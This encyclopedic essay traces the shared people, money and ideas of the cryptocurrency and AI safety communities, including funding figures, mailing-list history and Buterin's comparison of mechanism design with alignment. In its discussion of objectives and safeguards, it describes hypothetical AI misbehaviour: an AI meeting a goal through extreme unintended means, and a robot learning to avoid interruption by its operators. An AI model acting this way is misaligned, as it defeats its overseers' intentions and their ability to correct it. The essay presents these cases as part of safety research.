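# Cryptocurrency and AI safety: shared people, money and ideas

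## The two communities and how they meet

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including the loss of human control over it. Cryptocurrency is digital money that works without a bank. Instead, a network of computers records who owns what and follows common rules for changing that record. The two fields drew some of their early members from the same online circles, and writers in each have borrowed the other's ideas about incentives and governance. Several of AI safety's largest donors grew rich through cryptocurrency, and one large source of donations, the exchange FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022.

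### What AI safety works on, and who pays

Much of the field's early work concerned existential risk, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. He defined it in *Existential Risks* as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. A permanent global dictatorship would therefore qualify even if humanity survived. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

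The field now covers much more than that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sorts its research into four areas. Risk assessment includes tests that still work when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Work on building trustworthy systems includes filtering weapons-related material out of training data. Control means monitoring a system after its release and being able to intervene. Societal resilience, which became a separate area only in 2026, prepares for failures that the other work does not prevent, for instance by patching software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The document also covers sexual-abuse images and the mental health of chatbot users, so what counts as AI safety work depends on how broadly the field is defined.

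More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to that document. They work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, at government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, and at universities and nonprofits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which informs policymakers about the risks of the most capable AI systems, also drew on over 100 independent experts. Few people yet specialise in AI safety full-time. Organisations devoted to it employed roughly 1,100 people in 2025, by a count that misses many university researchers.

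Companies and governments pay their own AI safety staff, while many independent groups rely on donations. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the online grant platform Manifund, shows roughly where those donations come from.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Formerly Open Philanthropy; Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of its money |
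| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Adviser to major donors |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Swiss nonprofit |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Pooled fund with more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Jaan Tallinn's grant process, which Moskovitz joined as a funder in 2026 |

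Many of these numbers are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. Coefficient's $1 billion also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. Even so, funding is clearly concentrated. Coefficient accounted for about 72 per cent of the roughly $566 million that Manifund's funders gave in 2025. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate that the whole field spent only about $9 million in 2017, though that estimate used a different method from Manifund's.

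### Effective altruism and the rationalists

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Many of its members consider AI risk one of the most important problems, arguing that a catastrophe would harm future generations as well as living people, so the movement became a major source of AI safety's staff and funds. One such funder, Coefficient Giving, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna started with Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

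The rationalist community centers on LessWrong, a web forum where members worked out many early arguments about AI risk. Rationalists were first interested in how to reason well and effective altruists in how to give well, but many people belong to both communities. This overlap mattered a great deal because the early AI safety world was small. In *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* (2025), Tallinn recalled that when he first took an interest in the subject, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford. That is no longer true, and many people who now do safety research at companies, universities and state institutes have no tie to either group.

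### Blockchains, tokens and a club of ten

The cryptocurrency community is looser than the AI safety community. It includes programmers, investors, trading firms and researchers who study how to prevent cheating in cryptocurrency systems.

Ten friends form a club, and each puts in $100 worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain under common rules, with no central keeper. A change to the ledger counts only if those computers accept it, so no treasurer can secretly alter the club's balance. The club then issues one token to each member. A token is a unit of value or voting rights on a blockchain, and each of the club's tokens carries one vote.

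The club's $1,000 sits in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that moves assets automatically when its conditions hold. Seven days after a member makes a proposal, the contract pays out if more tokens have voted for it than against it. Suppose somebody proposes spending $300 to hire a hall, and six members vote yes and two vote no. A week after the proposal, the contract sends the $300, and nobody can hold the payment back. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group like this, whose smart contracts run its money and rules and whose members usually decide by token vote.

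The club forgot to require a minimum turnout. In August, with nine members on holiday, the tenth proposes to send herself the remaining $700 and casts the only vote. The contract pays her, following its code exactly, but the code did not capture what the members wanted. Tokens can also be sold, so a member who buys five more holds six of the ten votes and controls the treasury without breaking any rule.

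### Why both care about coordination

Writing better rules for such a club is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules that lead self-interested participants to a desired result. Ethereum depends on it. Its validators, the operators who approve new entries in the ledger, each lock up at least 32 ether as a deposit, and the network destroys part of the deposit of any validator who approves two conflicting versions. This gives validators an incentive to agree even though they are strangers with no reason to trust one another.

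Public goods pose a harder version of the problem. People can use a public good whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Suppose that every $10 a member gives to the club's tree-planting fund brings $3 of benefit to each of the ten members. If all ten give $10, each receives $30 in benefits, a gain of $20. But a member who gives nothing while the other nine give gains $27. Every member has the same incentive not to give, and if they all act on it, no trees get planted.

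An AI company deciding whether to slow down for more safety testing is in a similar position, since everyone would benefit from a safer world but only that company would fall behind its rivals. Casper and Mindermann argue that only coalitions of companies or countries can deal with many of AI's risks to society at large. Published safety research is also a public good, as is the free software that blockchains run on. People in both fields noticed the likeness early. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued in *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More* (2016) that both were trying to govern clever agents with simple, rigid rules. He also mentioned that Tallinn had proposed research into blockchains as a way to solve global coordination problems. Buterin appears throughout this history as a writer and donor.

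### A short timeline

- 1991–1992: The Extropians and Cypherpunks email lists opened, and their members debated digital cash, privacy and the far future of technology.
- 2000: The organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) opened, with smarter-than-human AI as its subject.
- 2009: The Bitcoin network started in January, and LessWrong opened the following month.
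- 2014: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, began work with Tallinn on its board.
- 2015: Ethereum went live and made smart contracts widely available.
- 2016: In June an attacker drained about a third of the money in The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, and Buterin published his essay on the two fields a few weeks later.
- 2017: MIRI received a gift of at least $500,000 from an anonymous Ethereum investor.
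- 2020: Tallinn made a five-year pledge to charity and tied its size to the price of ether.
- 2021: Buterin made a gift to the Future of Life Institute that left him, in the words of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, "our largest donor by far".
- 2022: FTX's philanthropic arm opened the FTX Future Fund in February, and the exchange filed for bankruptcy in November.
- 2023: Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar currency systems, each gave $1 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, the operator of LessWrong, as Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, recounts.
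- 28 November 2026: Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, attacked the idea that safety-minded AI companies should race to stay ahead, an idea that he ascribed to the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, one of his heroes since his teens.
- 3 December 2026: Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, carried the quarrel on to LessWrong by taking up the analogies in Alexander's reply to Buterin.

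### Which money counts as cryptocurrency money

Crypto-derived money means gifts made in tokens, or gifts from wealth that the donor earned mainly through tokens or cryptocurrency firms. A dollar grant from the FTX Future Fund therefore counts. The definition includes gifts in ordinary currency because donors can sell their tokens before giving. Other Internet's *Aping into Progress*, a report on cryptocurrency philanthropy, includes such gifts for the same reason.

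Buterin and McCaleb are easy to classify as cryptocurrency donors, but some others are not. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page, which lists donors who gave at least $500,000, describes three of them only as anonymous Ethereum investors. They may have invested in ether with money made elsewhere, so the description does not establish where most of their wealth came from.

Tallinn is the hardest case, and an important one because he gives so much. He made his first fortune as a co-founder of Skype and was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind. Kahn (2020) reported in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency by late 2020. The article covered his gift to the London firm Faculty AI of 350 ether in January 2018, then worth about $434,000, and 50 bitcoin in March 2020, worth about $316,000. Tallinn said he gave coins because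 selling them first would have meant paying tax and giving less.

In 2020 Tallinn tied his giving to ether by pledging to make grants each year worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest ether price. For 2021 the minimum was $14.4 million, and Tallinn (2022) reported grants of $22 million in *jaan tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview*. By 2024 the rise in ether had almost tripled the minimum to $42 million, and he made grants of $51 million. Those later grants can't be cleanly classed as Skype money or ether money, because his first stake came from software and an unknown share of its growth came from cryptocurrency. Mixed fortunes like this need their own category, since putting Tallinn on either side would move the total by tens of millions of dollars a year.

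Pooled funds also make it harder to trace where AI safety's money comes from. In SFF's main round for 2026, according to Manifund, Tallinn funds $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million, so a grantee may be spending Tallinn's mixed fortune, Moskovitz's Facebook wealth or both. The split matters for any tally of AI safety's income because SFF spends most of its money on AI, 86 per cent in 2025 according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

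### Priorities, resilience and reputation

Mailing-list archives and forum posts can show who knew whom and when an idea first appeared, and published arguments show which ideas each side took up. Field trials of blockchain voting and funding rules test whether the borrowed ideas work. Comparing the projects that cryptocurrency donors chose with those that other donors chose at the same time comes closest to showing whether the ties between the two communities changed what AI safety works on. But a donor who came to AI safety through LessWrong may have wanted to fund the same projects before growing rich, in which case the priorities came before the money.

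Financial records can partly show how well the field survived the loss of FTX's money. Tax returns and audited statements give amounts and dates. Court and bankruptcy records show which grants FTX had promised, which it paid, and what its estate later recovered. Comparing grant lists from before and after November 2022 helps show which groups found other donors, though a group that closed quietly or never opened may not appear in any of these records.

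Reputation is the hardest of the three to measure. Surveys and interviews record what people say they think of AI safety and effective altruism, but the answers depend on whom researchers asked and when. Press archives show how often reporters connected AI safety with FTX. Both AI and cryptocurrency interests now spend on American elections, partly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign filings list the donors and sums, but they can't show how much this spending changes voters' opinions of AI safety, which have many other sources.

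## Mailing lists, forums and careers: the people they share

The Extropians were a loose movement of the 1990s whose members hoped that technology would overcome ageing, scarcity and most other limits on human life. Many were programmers, and many were libertarians. In *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996), Hal Finney, a Californian programmer, recalled joining their email list in August 1991. He helped develop PGP, a program for encrypting email, and spent years on the list, where members argued about superintelligent machines before AI safety existed as a field. In 2009 he became the first person besides Bitcoin's creator to take part in a Bitcoin transaction.

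On Thanksgiving Day 1992 Tim May, a retired Intel physicist and member of the Extropians list, used it to recruit for a newer list, Cypherpunks, for people who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography. In *Cypherpunks List (fwd)*, May (1992) counted about a hundred subscribers, several of them Extropians, and explained how to join. Finney and another member had just built a remailer, a server that removes the sender's name from an email before passing it on. Others were working on digital cash and on ways for people using pseudonyms to earn a reputation. May wrote that Cypherpunks included socialists as well as libertarians and almost never argued about politics, which he joked would seem alien to readers of the Extropians list.

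Several Extropians went on to shape AI safety. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that became MIRI and later started LessWrong. The Observer's *The Tomorrow People* (1995) described the economist Robin Hanson as chief among the movement's thinkers. He was already promoting "idea futures", a market for betting on disputed questions. He and Yudkowsky later argued over how suddenly AI might overtake human abilities, and MIRI published their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

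Others, including Nick Szabo, went into digital money. Szabo developed the idea of the smart contract and designed bit gold, a forerunner of Bitcoin. CryptoCoinsNews reported that he spoke about smart contracts at the Extropy Institute's 2001 conference.

For a while the two subjects shared an audience. In September 1998 Hanson disputed a claim by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge about the timing of the Singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than people would make the future hard to foresee. Finney (1998) joined in, writing that people might be like ants to such machines, but that ants can still predict some of what humans do, so simple principles such as selection and evolution might help us predict some of the machines' behavior. Eleven weeks later a fellow subscriber, Wei Dai, announced a design for digital money that the Bitcoin paper later cited.

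### How large was the overlap?

*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, reproduces Wikipedia's list of eleven notable members. Five of them (Bostrom, Dai, Hanson, Yudkowsky and the engineer Eric Drexler) wrote on long-term questions about AI that the safety field later took up. Three (Dai, Finney and Szabo) designed forerunners of Bitcoin. Only Dai belongs to both groups, although Finney also wrote on LessWrong. None of the other four (Julian Assange, Todd Huffman, Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil) is known mainly for AI safety or cryptocurrency.

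*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. The eleven that Wikipedia names are about 0.5% of those authors. Wikipedia lists them because they became famous, so they don't show what the others went on to do.

Lists of names can also be wrong. Protos' *Lifeboat Foundation's donations are a blast from crypto past* connects the foundation, a small group that says it protects humanity, with Ethereum co-founders Vitalik Buterin and Charles Hoskinson, and names Jaan Tallinn as a donor. The foundation's records also include a donation of less than $5 from another cryptocurrency founder, J.R. Willett, who told Protos he had never donated.

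The size of the Cypherpunks list is also uncertain. *How big is Cypherpunks?* (1994) reports about 700 subscribers, then about 400 after a technical failure removed some of them. Many of the original 700 may have been dormant accounts. cryptoanarchy.wiki's *What is the Cypherpunks Mailing List?* gives an estimate of 2,000 subscribers for 1997.

Counting the shared people properly would mean matching authors' names across the Extropians, Cypherpunks and LessWrong archives and looking up what those people did later. Suppose that 30 of the 2,000 Extropian authors later worked on AI safety and 30 later worked on cryptocurrency. If the two choices were unrelated, the expected number who did both would be 30 × 30 / 2,000, or 0.45. Finding five would therefore indicate a strong connection. Explaining the connection would also require a comparison group, such as a programmers' mailing list from the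 same years whose members had no interest in the far future.

Such a count would be incomplete for the list's early years. In Yudkowsky (1999), *Re: Nextropians*, the young Yudkowsky learned from another subscriber that the list had begun as a members-only service, with no archive from that time. He was horrified at the thought of five years of lost messages. May was recruiting Extropians for Cypherpunks during those years. Finney did have some copies, and had mentioned in 1996 that he kept his own archive and might repost the oldest messages.

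### A market inside the computer

One attempt to join markets and AI is older than either list. In 1988 Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, and the computer scientist Mark S. Miller published three papers on what they called agoric computing, after the *agora*, the Greek marketplace. In *Markets and Computation*, they proposed that programs should buy and sell the resources of the computers they run on. The owners of memory or processor time would charge for it. Each program would pass its costs on to whatever program or person used it, and could add a royalty for its author.

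A program might store the answer to a long calculation because recomputing it would cost 4 cents, one customer asks for it every day, and memory costs only 1 cent a day. If other programs start to need memory and the price rises to 5 cents a day, it becomes cheaper to delete the answer and recompute it on request. The memory then goes to programs for which it is worth more, and no central scheduler has to track what any of them is doing.

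Miller and Drexler pointed out that a computer system can make a rule impossible to break, while a legal system can only punish people who break it. Smart contracts later relied on the same difference. Miller and Drexler also suggested that large agoric systems could help to produce artificial intelligence, and were optimistic about this. They thought consumers' choices could make software serve human purposes better than anything programmers could plan or understand. AI safety researchers tend to be uneasy about powerful software that nobody understands, even if consumers choose it.

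Drexler later became a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and wrote about the safety of advanced AI. Miller co-founded Agoric, a smart-contract company that took its name from their papers and hosts them on its website.

### Wei Dai, from b-money to decision theory

Dai is the best example of someone who did original work in both fields, and his posts are unusually easy to trace. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists threads he started on Cypherpunks from 1994, the Extropians list from 1997, SL4 (a list about the Singularity) from 2002, and LessWrong from April 2009, two months after it opened. That month he was also posting tips about making encryption software run faster on a separate list.

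Wei Dai announced b-money on the Cypherpunks mailing list on 26 November 1998, soon after leaving university. The announcement was a single sentence at the end of a message about PipeNet, his system for anonymous communication (Dai 1998, *Wei Dai's original b-money announcement alongside PipeNet 1.1*). B-money was meant to let people who knew each other only by pseudonyms pay one another and enforce contracts without a bank or court.

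In the first version of b-money, every participant keeps a full record of how much each pseudonym owns. To pay Bob five units, Alice broadcasts a signed message, and everybody subtracts five from her balance and adds five to his. Participants create new money by solving computing problems, and others can check how much computing each solution took. If some participants miss Alice's message, their records no longer agree with everyone else's, and she may be able to spend the same money again. In Dai's second version, a smaller group of servers keeps the records, and they must put down deposits that they lose if they cheat. Ethereum's validators put down deposits for much the same reason.

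Bitcoin solved the problem differently. Its computers group payments into a chain that takes computing work to extend, and everyone accepts the longest chain as the true record. An attacker who wants to rewrite an old payment has to redo all the work done since then and overtake everybody else.

Satoshi Nakamoto, the name used by Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, seems to have designed Bitcoin without drawing on b-money. *Wei Dai/Satoshi Nakamoto 2009 Bitcoin emails* includes a message of 22 August 2008 in which Nakamoto, with a paper almost ready for release, asked Dai when he had published b-money, guessing 2006. The cryptographer Adam Back had noticed that the two designs were similar and sent Nakamoto to Dai's page. The citation of b-money therefore shows that Dai had a similar idea ten years earlier, but it is poor evidence that Bitcoin grew out of his proposal. Nakamoto wrote to Dai again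 in January 2009, when the software came out, saying it achieved nearly all of b-money's goals.

Seven months later Dai posted "Towards a New Decision Theory" on LessWrong. It introduced what became updateless decision theory, which some AI safety researchers have used to think about how a very capable AI should make choices. Under ordinary decision theories, an agent revises its beliefs when it learns something and then picks the best available action. Dai's agent instead works out in advance which rule for responding to whatever it might learn would do best on average, and then follows that rule.

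The difference is easiest to see in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, for which Dai wrote a LessWrong wiki page on the same day. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. An agent that reasons in the ordinary way refuses to pay once it knows the coin landed tails, because paying would only lose it $100. Dai's agent pays because it follows the rule of paying on tails, which before the toss is worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100).

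Wei Dai's posts on both cryptography and AI deal with how to keep commitments when nobody can force you to, a problem b-money was also supposed to solve. The theme shows in their titles: "towards a theory of reputation" on Cypherpunks in 1995, "prove your source code" on SL4 in 2008, and "An Alternative Approach to AI Cooperation" on LessWrong in 2009. Dai may not have seen this work as one project. His 2018 homepage lists cryptography and AI safety under separate headings, along with a company that was building a blockchain.

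He did draw a lesson about AI from Bitcoin. Dai (2013), in *Wei Dai's comments on Bitcoin*, judged its monetary policy a failure because the fixed supply of coins made the price volatile. He partly blamed himself, since Nakamoto had asked for comments on the draft and he had never sent any. He wrote that if it was already too late to change the policy or replace Bitcoin, then Bitcoin resembled self-improving AI, where getting the first one right may be critical. He also thought it offered evidence of how hard such a project is for a small group outside universities, companies and governments.

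### Bitcoin on LessWrong

The first LessWrong post about Bitcoin, "Making money with Bitcoin?", appeared in February 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents. The poster was Clippy, an account run in the character of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, a favourite example of how a harmless-sounding goal could end in disaster. Clippy liked the idea that software could earn money and pay people to do jobs without opening a bank account. Someone asked in a later thread whether this would be a safety problem if Clippy was right.

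Less Wrong had new Bitcoin threads every month or so in 2011 while the price was rising, but they stopped after it crashed. *Less Wrong used to like Bitcoin before it was cool*, a thread from about 2012, asked whether the topic had simply lost its social standing. It also mentioned that Thomas McCabe, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), ran a Bitcoin exchange service, and invited readers who had lost interest to send the institute their remaining coins.

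Bitcoin was never one of the forum's main subjects. LessWrong's *Cryptocurrency & Blockchain* tag covers only about 60 posts on a site with tens of thousands. Four are from 2011, none are from 2012 to 2014, and 21 are from 2021, when prices were booming. The tag misses some older posts, including the 2012 thread, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks. Still, interest on LessWrong seems to have risen and fallen with the price, as it did elsewhere.

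The members who did discuss Bitcoin early made some very good predictions. The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in 2011 that a coin might one day be worth more than $10,000. In *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (2018), Scott Alexander examined what the community had done with that advice, using a survey of readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, from around the end of 2017.

| Group | Made over $1,000 from cryptocurrency | Made over $100,000 |
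|---|---|---|
| All readers in the survey | 9% | no figure |
| Readers who had come from LessWrong | 15% | 3% |

Alexander used readers who came from LessWrong as a stand-in for its long-time members. Of this group, 97 per cent had not made $100,000, although ten dollars spent at 91 cents a coin would have bought about eleven bitcoins, worth more than $120,000 when he was writing. He gave the community a C and himself an F. He had agreed with the early posts and looked up how to buy Bitcoin, but gave up after finding a lot of technical instructions.

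The grades are harder to defend than the numbers. Without figures for a similar group, such as Silicon Valley programmers of the same age, nobody can say whether 15 per cent is a lot. The survey relied on self-reported gains, and people who had made a fortune may have been keener to answer. Some LessWrong readers must also have joined long after 2011, by which time coins were no longer cheap.

A few very large fortunes matter more to the history of AI safety funding than the averages do. Two of the best-known belong to Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who made them by building cryptocurrencies rather than by following LessWrong's tips. In *The Inevitable Speech About Crypto*, Alexander thanked both of them, along with Tallinn, for supporting MIRI and other groups in his circle.

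### Later careers

Tallinn, who had worked on the file-sharing program Kazaa and then on Skype, came to AI before cryptocurrency. Kahn traces his worry about superhuman AI to his early investment in DeepMind. By the time Ethereum went live in 2015, he had already helped found two organisations concerned with existential risk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. Cryptocurrency gave him more money to spend on a cause he already supported. He also helped fund Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded FTX.

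Buterin came from the cryptocurrency side. He was a teenage Bitcoin journalist, and already an admirer of Alexander, before he helped start Ethereum. In March 2015, four months before Ethereum's launch, he posted "Bitcoin value and small probability / high impact arguments" on LessWrong. In it, he asked about a kind of argument that many LessWrong members used for AI risk, in which a small chance of an enormous outcome justifies acting now.

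The programmer David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, worked at Protocol Labs, the company behind the data-storage network Filecoin. In February 2022 he posted "Cryptoepistemology" on LessWrong. The following year he joined ARIA, a British government research agency, to run Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims for mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. Evan Miyazono, another Protocol Labs researcher, left to start Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that works on similar problems. Their skills carried over well because blockchain engineers also need proofs that code will behave as intended, since a mistake in a smart contract can lose money permanently.

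Leopold Aschenbrenner worked for the FTX Future Fund in 2022 and joined OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI in 2023. He often appears on lists of people who moved from cryptocurrency to AI safety, but he chose charitable grants at the fund and did not work on blockchains. Cryptocurrency money paid for some early careers in AI safety, including his.

### A day at Zuzalu

In spring 2023 Buterin helped organise Zuzalu, a temporary town on the coast of Montenegro where about 200 people lived together for two months. On 7 May it hosted a workshop on cryptocurrency and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The workshop's programme, Flashbots' *From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol* (2023), opens with a passage from Buterin's 2016 essay. Flashbots is a research group that studies how people profit from choosing the order of transactions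 on Ethereum.

Buterin spoke in the morning about good and bad futures with AI. In the afternoon session on AI alignment, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, gave a talk on the history of the field, and there was a conversation with Nate Soares, who led MIRI. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who had spent a year on leave at OpenAI, followed. In the next session, for blockchain researchers, Phil Daian and Xinyuan Sun of Flashbots compared alignment with the incentive problems of Ethereum, and Barry Whitehat discussed cryptographic tools against bribery.

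The programme kept the two fields apart for most of the day. Speakers from both shared only one session, a 15-minute discussion among Daian, Sun and Deger Turan, who had presented an alignment proposal of Dalrymple's earlier that afternoon. Only Daniel Kang gave a talk in each field. The organisers were more ambitious in their notes, where they asked whether AI systems could combine cryptographic commitments with functional decision theory, which Soares and Yudkowsky had developed partly from Dai's work. The combination would have drawn on both fields Dai had worked in, cryptography and decision theory.

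A programme is good evidence that these people knew of one another and were willing to spend a day together. It doesn't give attendance figures or show whether the event changed anyone's research. Joint papers or new jobs in the following year would be better evidence of that.

### Common lineage or shared taste?

*A double feature on the extropians* (2023) argues for a common lineage. It credits the Extropians with a lasting influence on effective altruism and rationalism, and counts Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Drexler as members, along with Dai, Finney and Szabo, whom it calls the likely candidates for Nakamoto. The claim about Nakamoto is weak evidence, because Nakamoto's identity is unknown. Dai has said that he is not Nakamoto and that he is fairly sure Szabo isn't either, because Nakamoto's early emails show no knowledge of bit gold.

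The alternative explanation is shared taste. Programmers who distrust central authority, enjoy thinking about incentives and take strange arguments seriously might become interested in both subjects without anyone introducing them. If so, we should find people who arrived by separate routes, and people on different lists who had read the same books before they met.

There is good evidence of separate routes. Tallinn and Buterin came to the overlap long after the 1990s lists, from opposite directions, and Nakamoto worked out Bitcoin before hearing about b-money. The clearest case of shared reading is Vinge's novels, which gave their fans a reason to be interested in both cryptography and superintelligence. May told the Extropians in 1992 that *True Names* described the Cypherpunks better than the usual stories about punk outlaws and virtual reality. Dai (1995) discussed another Vinge novel,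 *A Fire Upon the Deep*, on Cypherpunks more than two years before he started his first thread on the Extropians list.

Another sign of shared taste is the observation in Alexander's essay that LessWrong members were unusually fond of bets that would almost certainly fail but would bring enormous benefits if they succeeded. His examples were Bitcoin, cryonics and work on superintelligent AI. Buterin's 2015 post was about the same kind of bet.

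Shared taste alone cannot explain some of the direct links among the founders. Dai kept raising his questions about cooperation as he moved from list to list over fifteen years. May advertised one list on the other. Bitcoin first appeared on the Cryptography mailing list, whose owner, Perry Metzger, was an Extropian, and Finney explained the idea to the other subscribers there. Perhaps a dozen people from the 1990s were directly connected in this way. Shared taste looks like the better explanation for those who arrived after about 2010, though LessWrong also helped by letting newcomers read what the older group had written.

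Citations can help trace where ideas came from, separately from the people involved. Bitcoin's paper has eight references, and two of them, b-money and Back's Hashcash, came from the Cypherpunks. The other six deal with timestamps, hash trees and probability, and none is an Extropian text or an agoric paper. A wider study would count how often early papers on cryptocurrency and AI safety cite the same sources, then compare this with the overlap between other neighbouring subjects, such as cryptography and economics. It would also have to include acknowledgements and archived emails, because b-money began as a text file on Dai's website, and Nakamoto cited it only after Back pointed it out.

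## Published arguments: the ideas each took from the other

Buterin published his essay on cryptoeconomics and existential risk on 4 July 2016, while Ethereum's developers were arguing over whether to reverse the June theft from The DAO. He had noticed that several people known for thinking about the far future were becoming interested in blockchains, and he considered whether this was only a matter of shared taste. After Jaan Tallinn commented on a draft, Buterin concluded that the two fields were working on the same problem.

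Buterin described AI safety and cryptoeconomics as sharing the problem of governing something complex and clever with something simple and rigid. AI safety researchers have to give a machine a goal, and the machine may pursue it in ways they can't foresee. Cryptoeconomics combines mechanism design with cryptography to secure blockchains, and its researchers have to write fixed rules for validators who can always think up new ways to cheat. Buterin compared AI safety to agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, and cryptoeconomics to agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150.

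### Objectives that miss the point

Buterin imagined telling a superintelligent AI to cure cancer. The most reliable method might be to kill everyone, since nobody would then have cancer. If its makers ruled out killing, the AI might freeze everybody instead. AI safety writers called this failure edge instantiation, in which a machine satisfies its goal as written with an extreme solution that nobody intended.

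Buterin saw the same difficulty in a proposal by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle to run a democracy as a DAO. Merkle wanted to ask citizens every year how satisfied they were, and to pass a law if betting markets predicted that it would raise the total score. This is a form of futarchy, a system of government in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. Buterin wrote that the score would have to rise with the things people want, fall as existential risks grow, and be so easy to measure that nobody could turn the measuring into a political battle.

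The DAO gave him a real case. Its contract included a splitting function, which let investors leave with their share of the fund but sent out their ether before reducing their balance. The attacker wrote a contract that called the function again as soon as it received the ether, before the balance changed. A cash machine with the same fault would let a customer with $100 in her account withdraw $100 repeatedly until the machine was empty.

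The DAO is good evidence that code can differ from what its developers meant, but it matches the cancer example less closely. The DAO's developers knew what they wanted the function to do and made a mistake in writing it. Better testing might have caught the mistake, and a correct version would have done its job. The cancer-curing AI's makers could write flawless code and still fail, because they left out most of what they care about. Buterin recognised this limit, writing that human values are too complex for anyone to prove in general that a program is honest.

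### Safeguards for DAOs and for AI

After the attack, some developers proposed giving DAOs curators with limited power over the organisation's assets. Curators would have enough power to rescue a DAO from an attack, but not enough to do more than moderate damage if they turned against it. Buterin, who had been a curator of The DAO, saw a similarity to research on safe interruptibility.

Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute in Oxford had just published a paper on that subject, "Safely Interruptible Agents". They described a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more useful job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, an operator switches the robot off and carries it in. These interruptions reduce the reward it earns outside, so it may learn to stay indoors even in dry weather. Orseau and Armstrong worked out how to change the learning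 process so that interruptions don't distort what the robot learns. The similarity to curators is loose, because Orseau and Armstrong worried about how the machine would respond to the switch, while developers limit curators because they worry about the people holding it.

Delays are a simpler safeguard. The DAO's rules kept the attacker from spending the stolen ether for about four weeks. In that time, the developers wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that moved the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the new version on 20 July. A minority refused because they believed nobody should rewrite the ledger, and they kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

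A delay only helps if the program enforces it. Developers can confirm this through formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated condition. They could prove, for example, that a DAO can't take a certain kind of action in less than seven days, or that it must wait 48 hours if the curators vote to flip a switch. Buterin suggested that similar proofs could rule out simple bugs in an AI's reward function, the part of the program that scores its behaviour.

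He thought decentralisation was the most important lesson from cryptocurrency. If several teams build the same component independently, a mistake by one team is less likely to pass through the whole system unnoticed.

One of his suggestions took an idea from AI safety to cryptocurrency. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. Programs that can read each other's source code can still cooperate, because each can commit to cooperating with any program that has made the same commitment. Alexander had taken the idea further in a short story with a "values handshake", in which two agents agree to pursue the average of their goals.

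Suppose two AIs each control 50 factories, and one wants paperclips while the other wants staples. A war would destroy 60 factories and leave the winner with 40, so with even odds each can expect 20 factories' worth of what it wants. If both instead commit to valuing paperclips and staples equally, they can keep all 100 factories and use 50 for each product.

Buterin thought that a DAO could make such commitments because anyone can read its code. He had already argued in "Superrationality and DAOs" that an organisation with public decision rules can prove its good intentions better than an ordinary company can. *Proof of Stake*, a collection of his essays, reprints both that essay and the 2016 one.

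### Where the analogy fails

Ethereum's designers set up conditions that make its penalties work. Every approval carries a validator's digital signature, so if a validator approves two conflicting ledgers, its signatures prove it cheated. Validators also want to get back the ether they deposited. Thousands of other computers enforce each penalty, so no validator can cancel its own.

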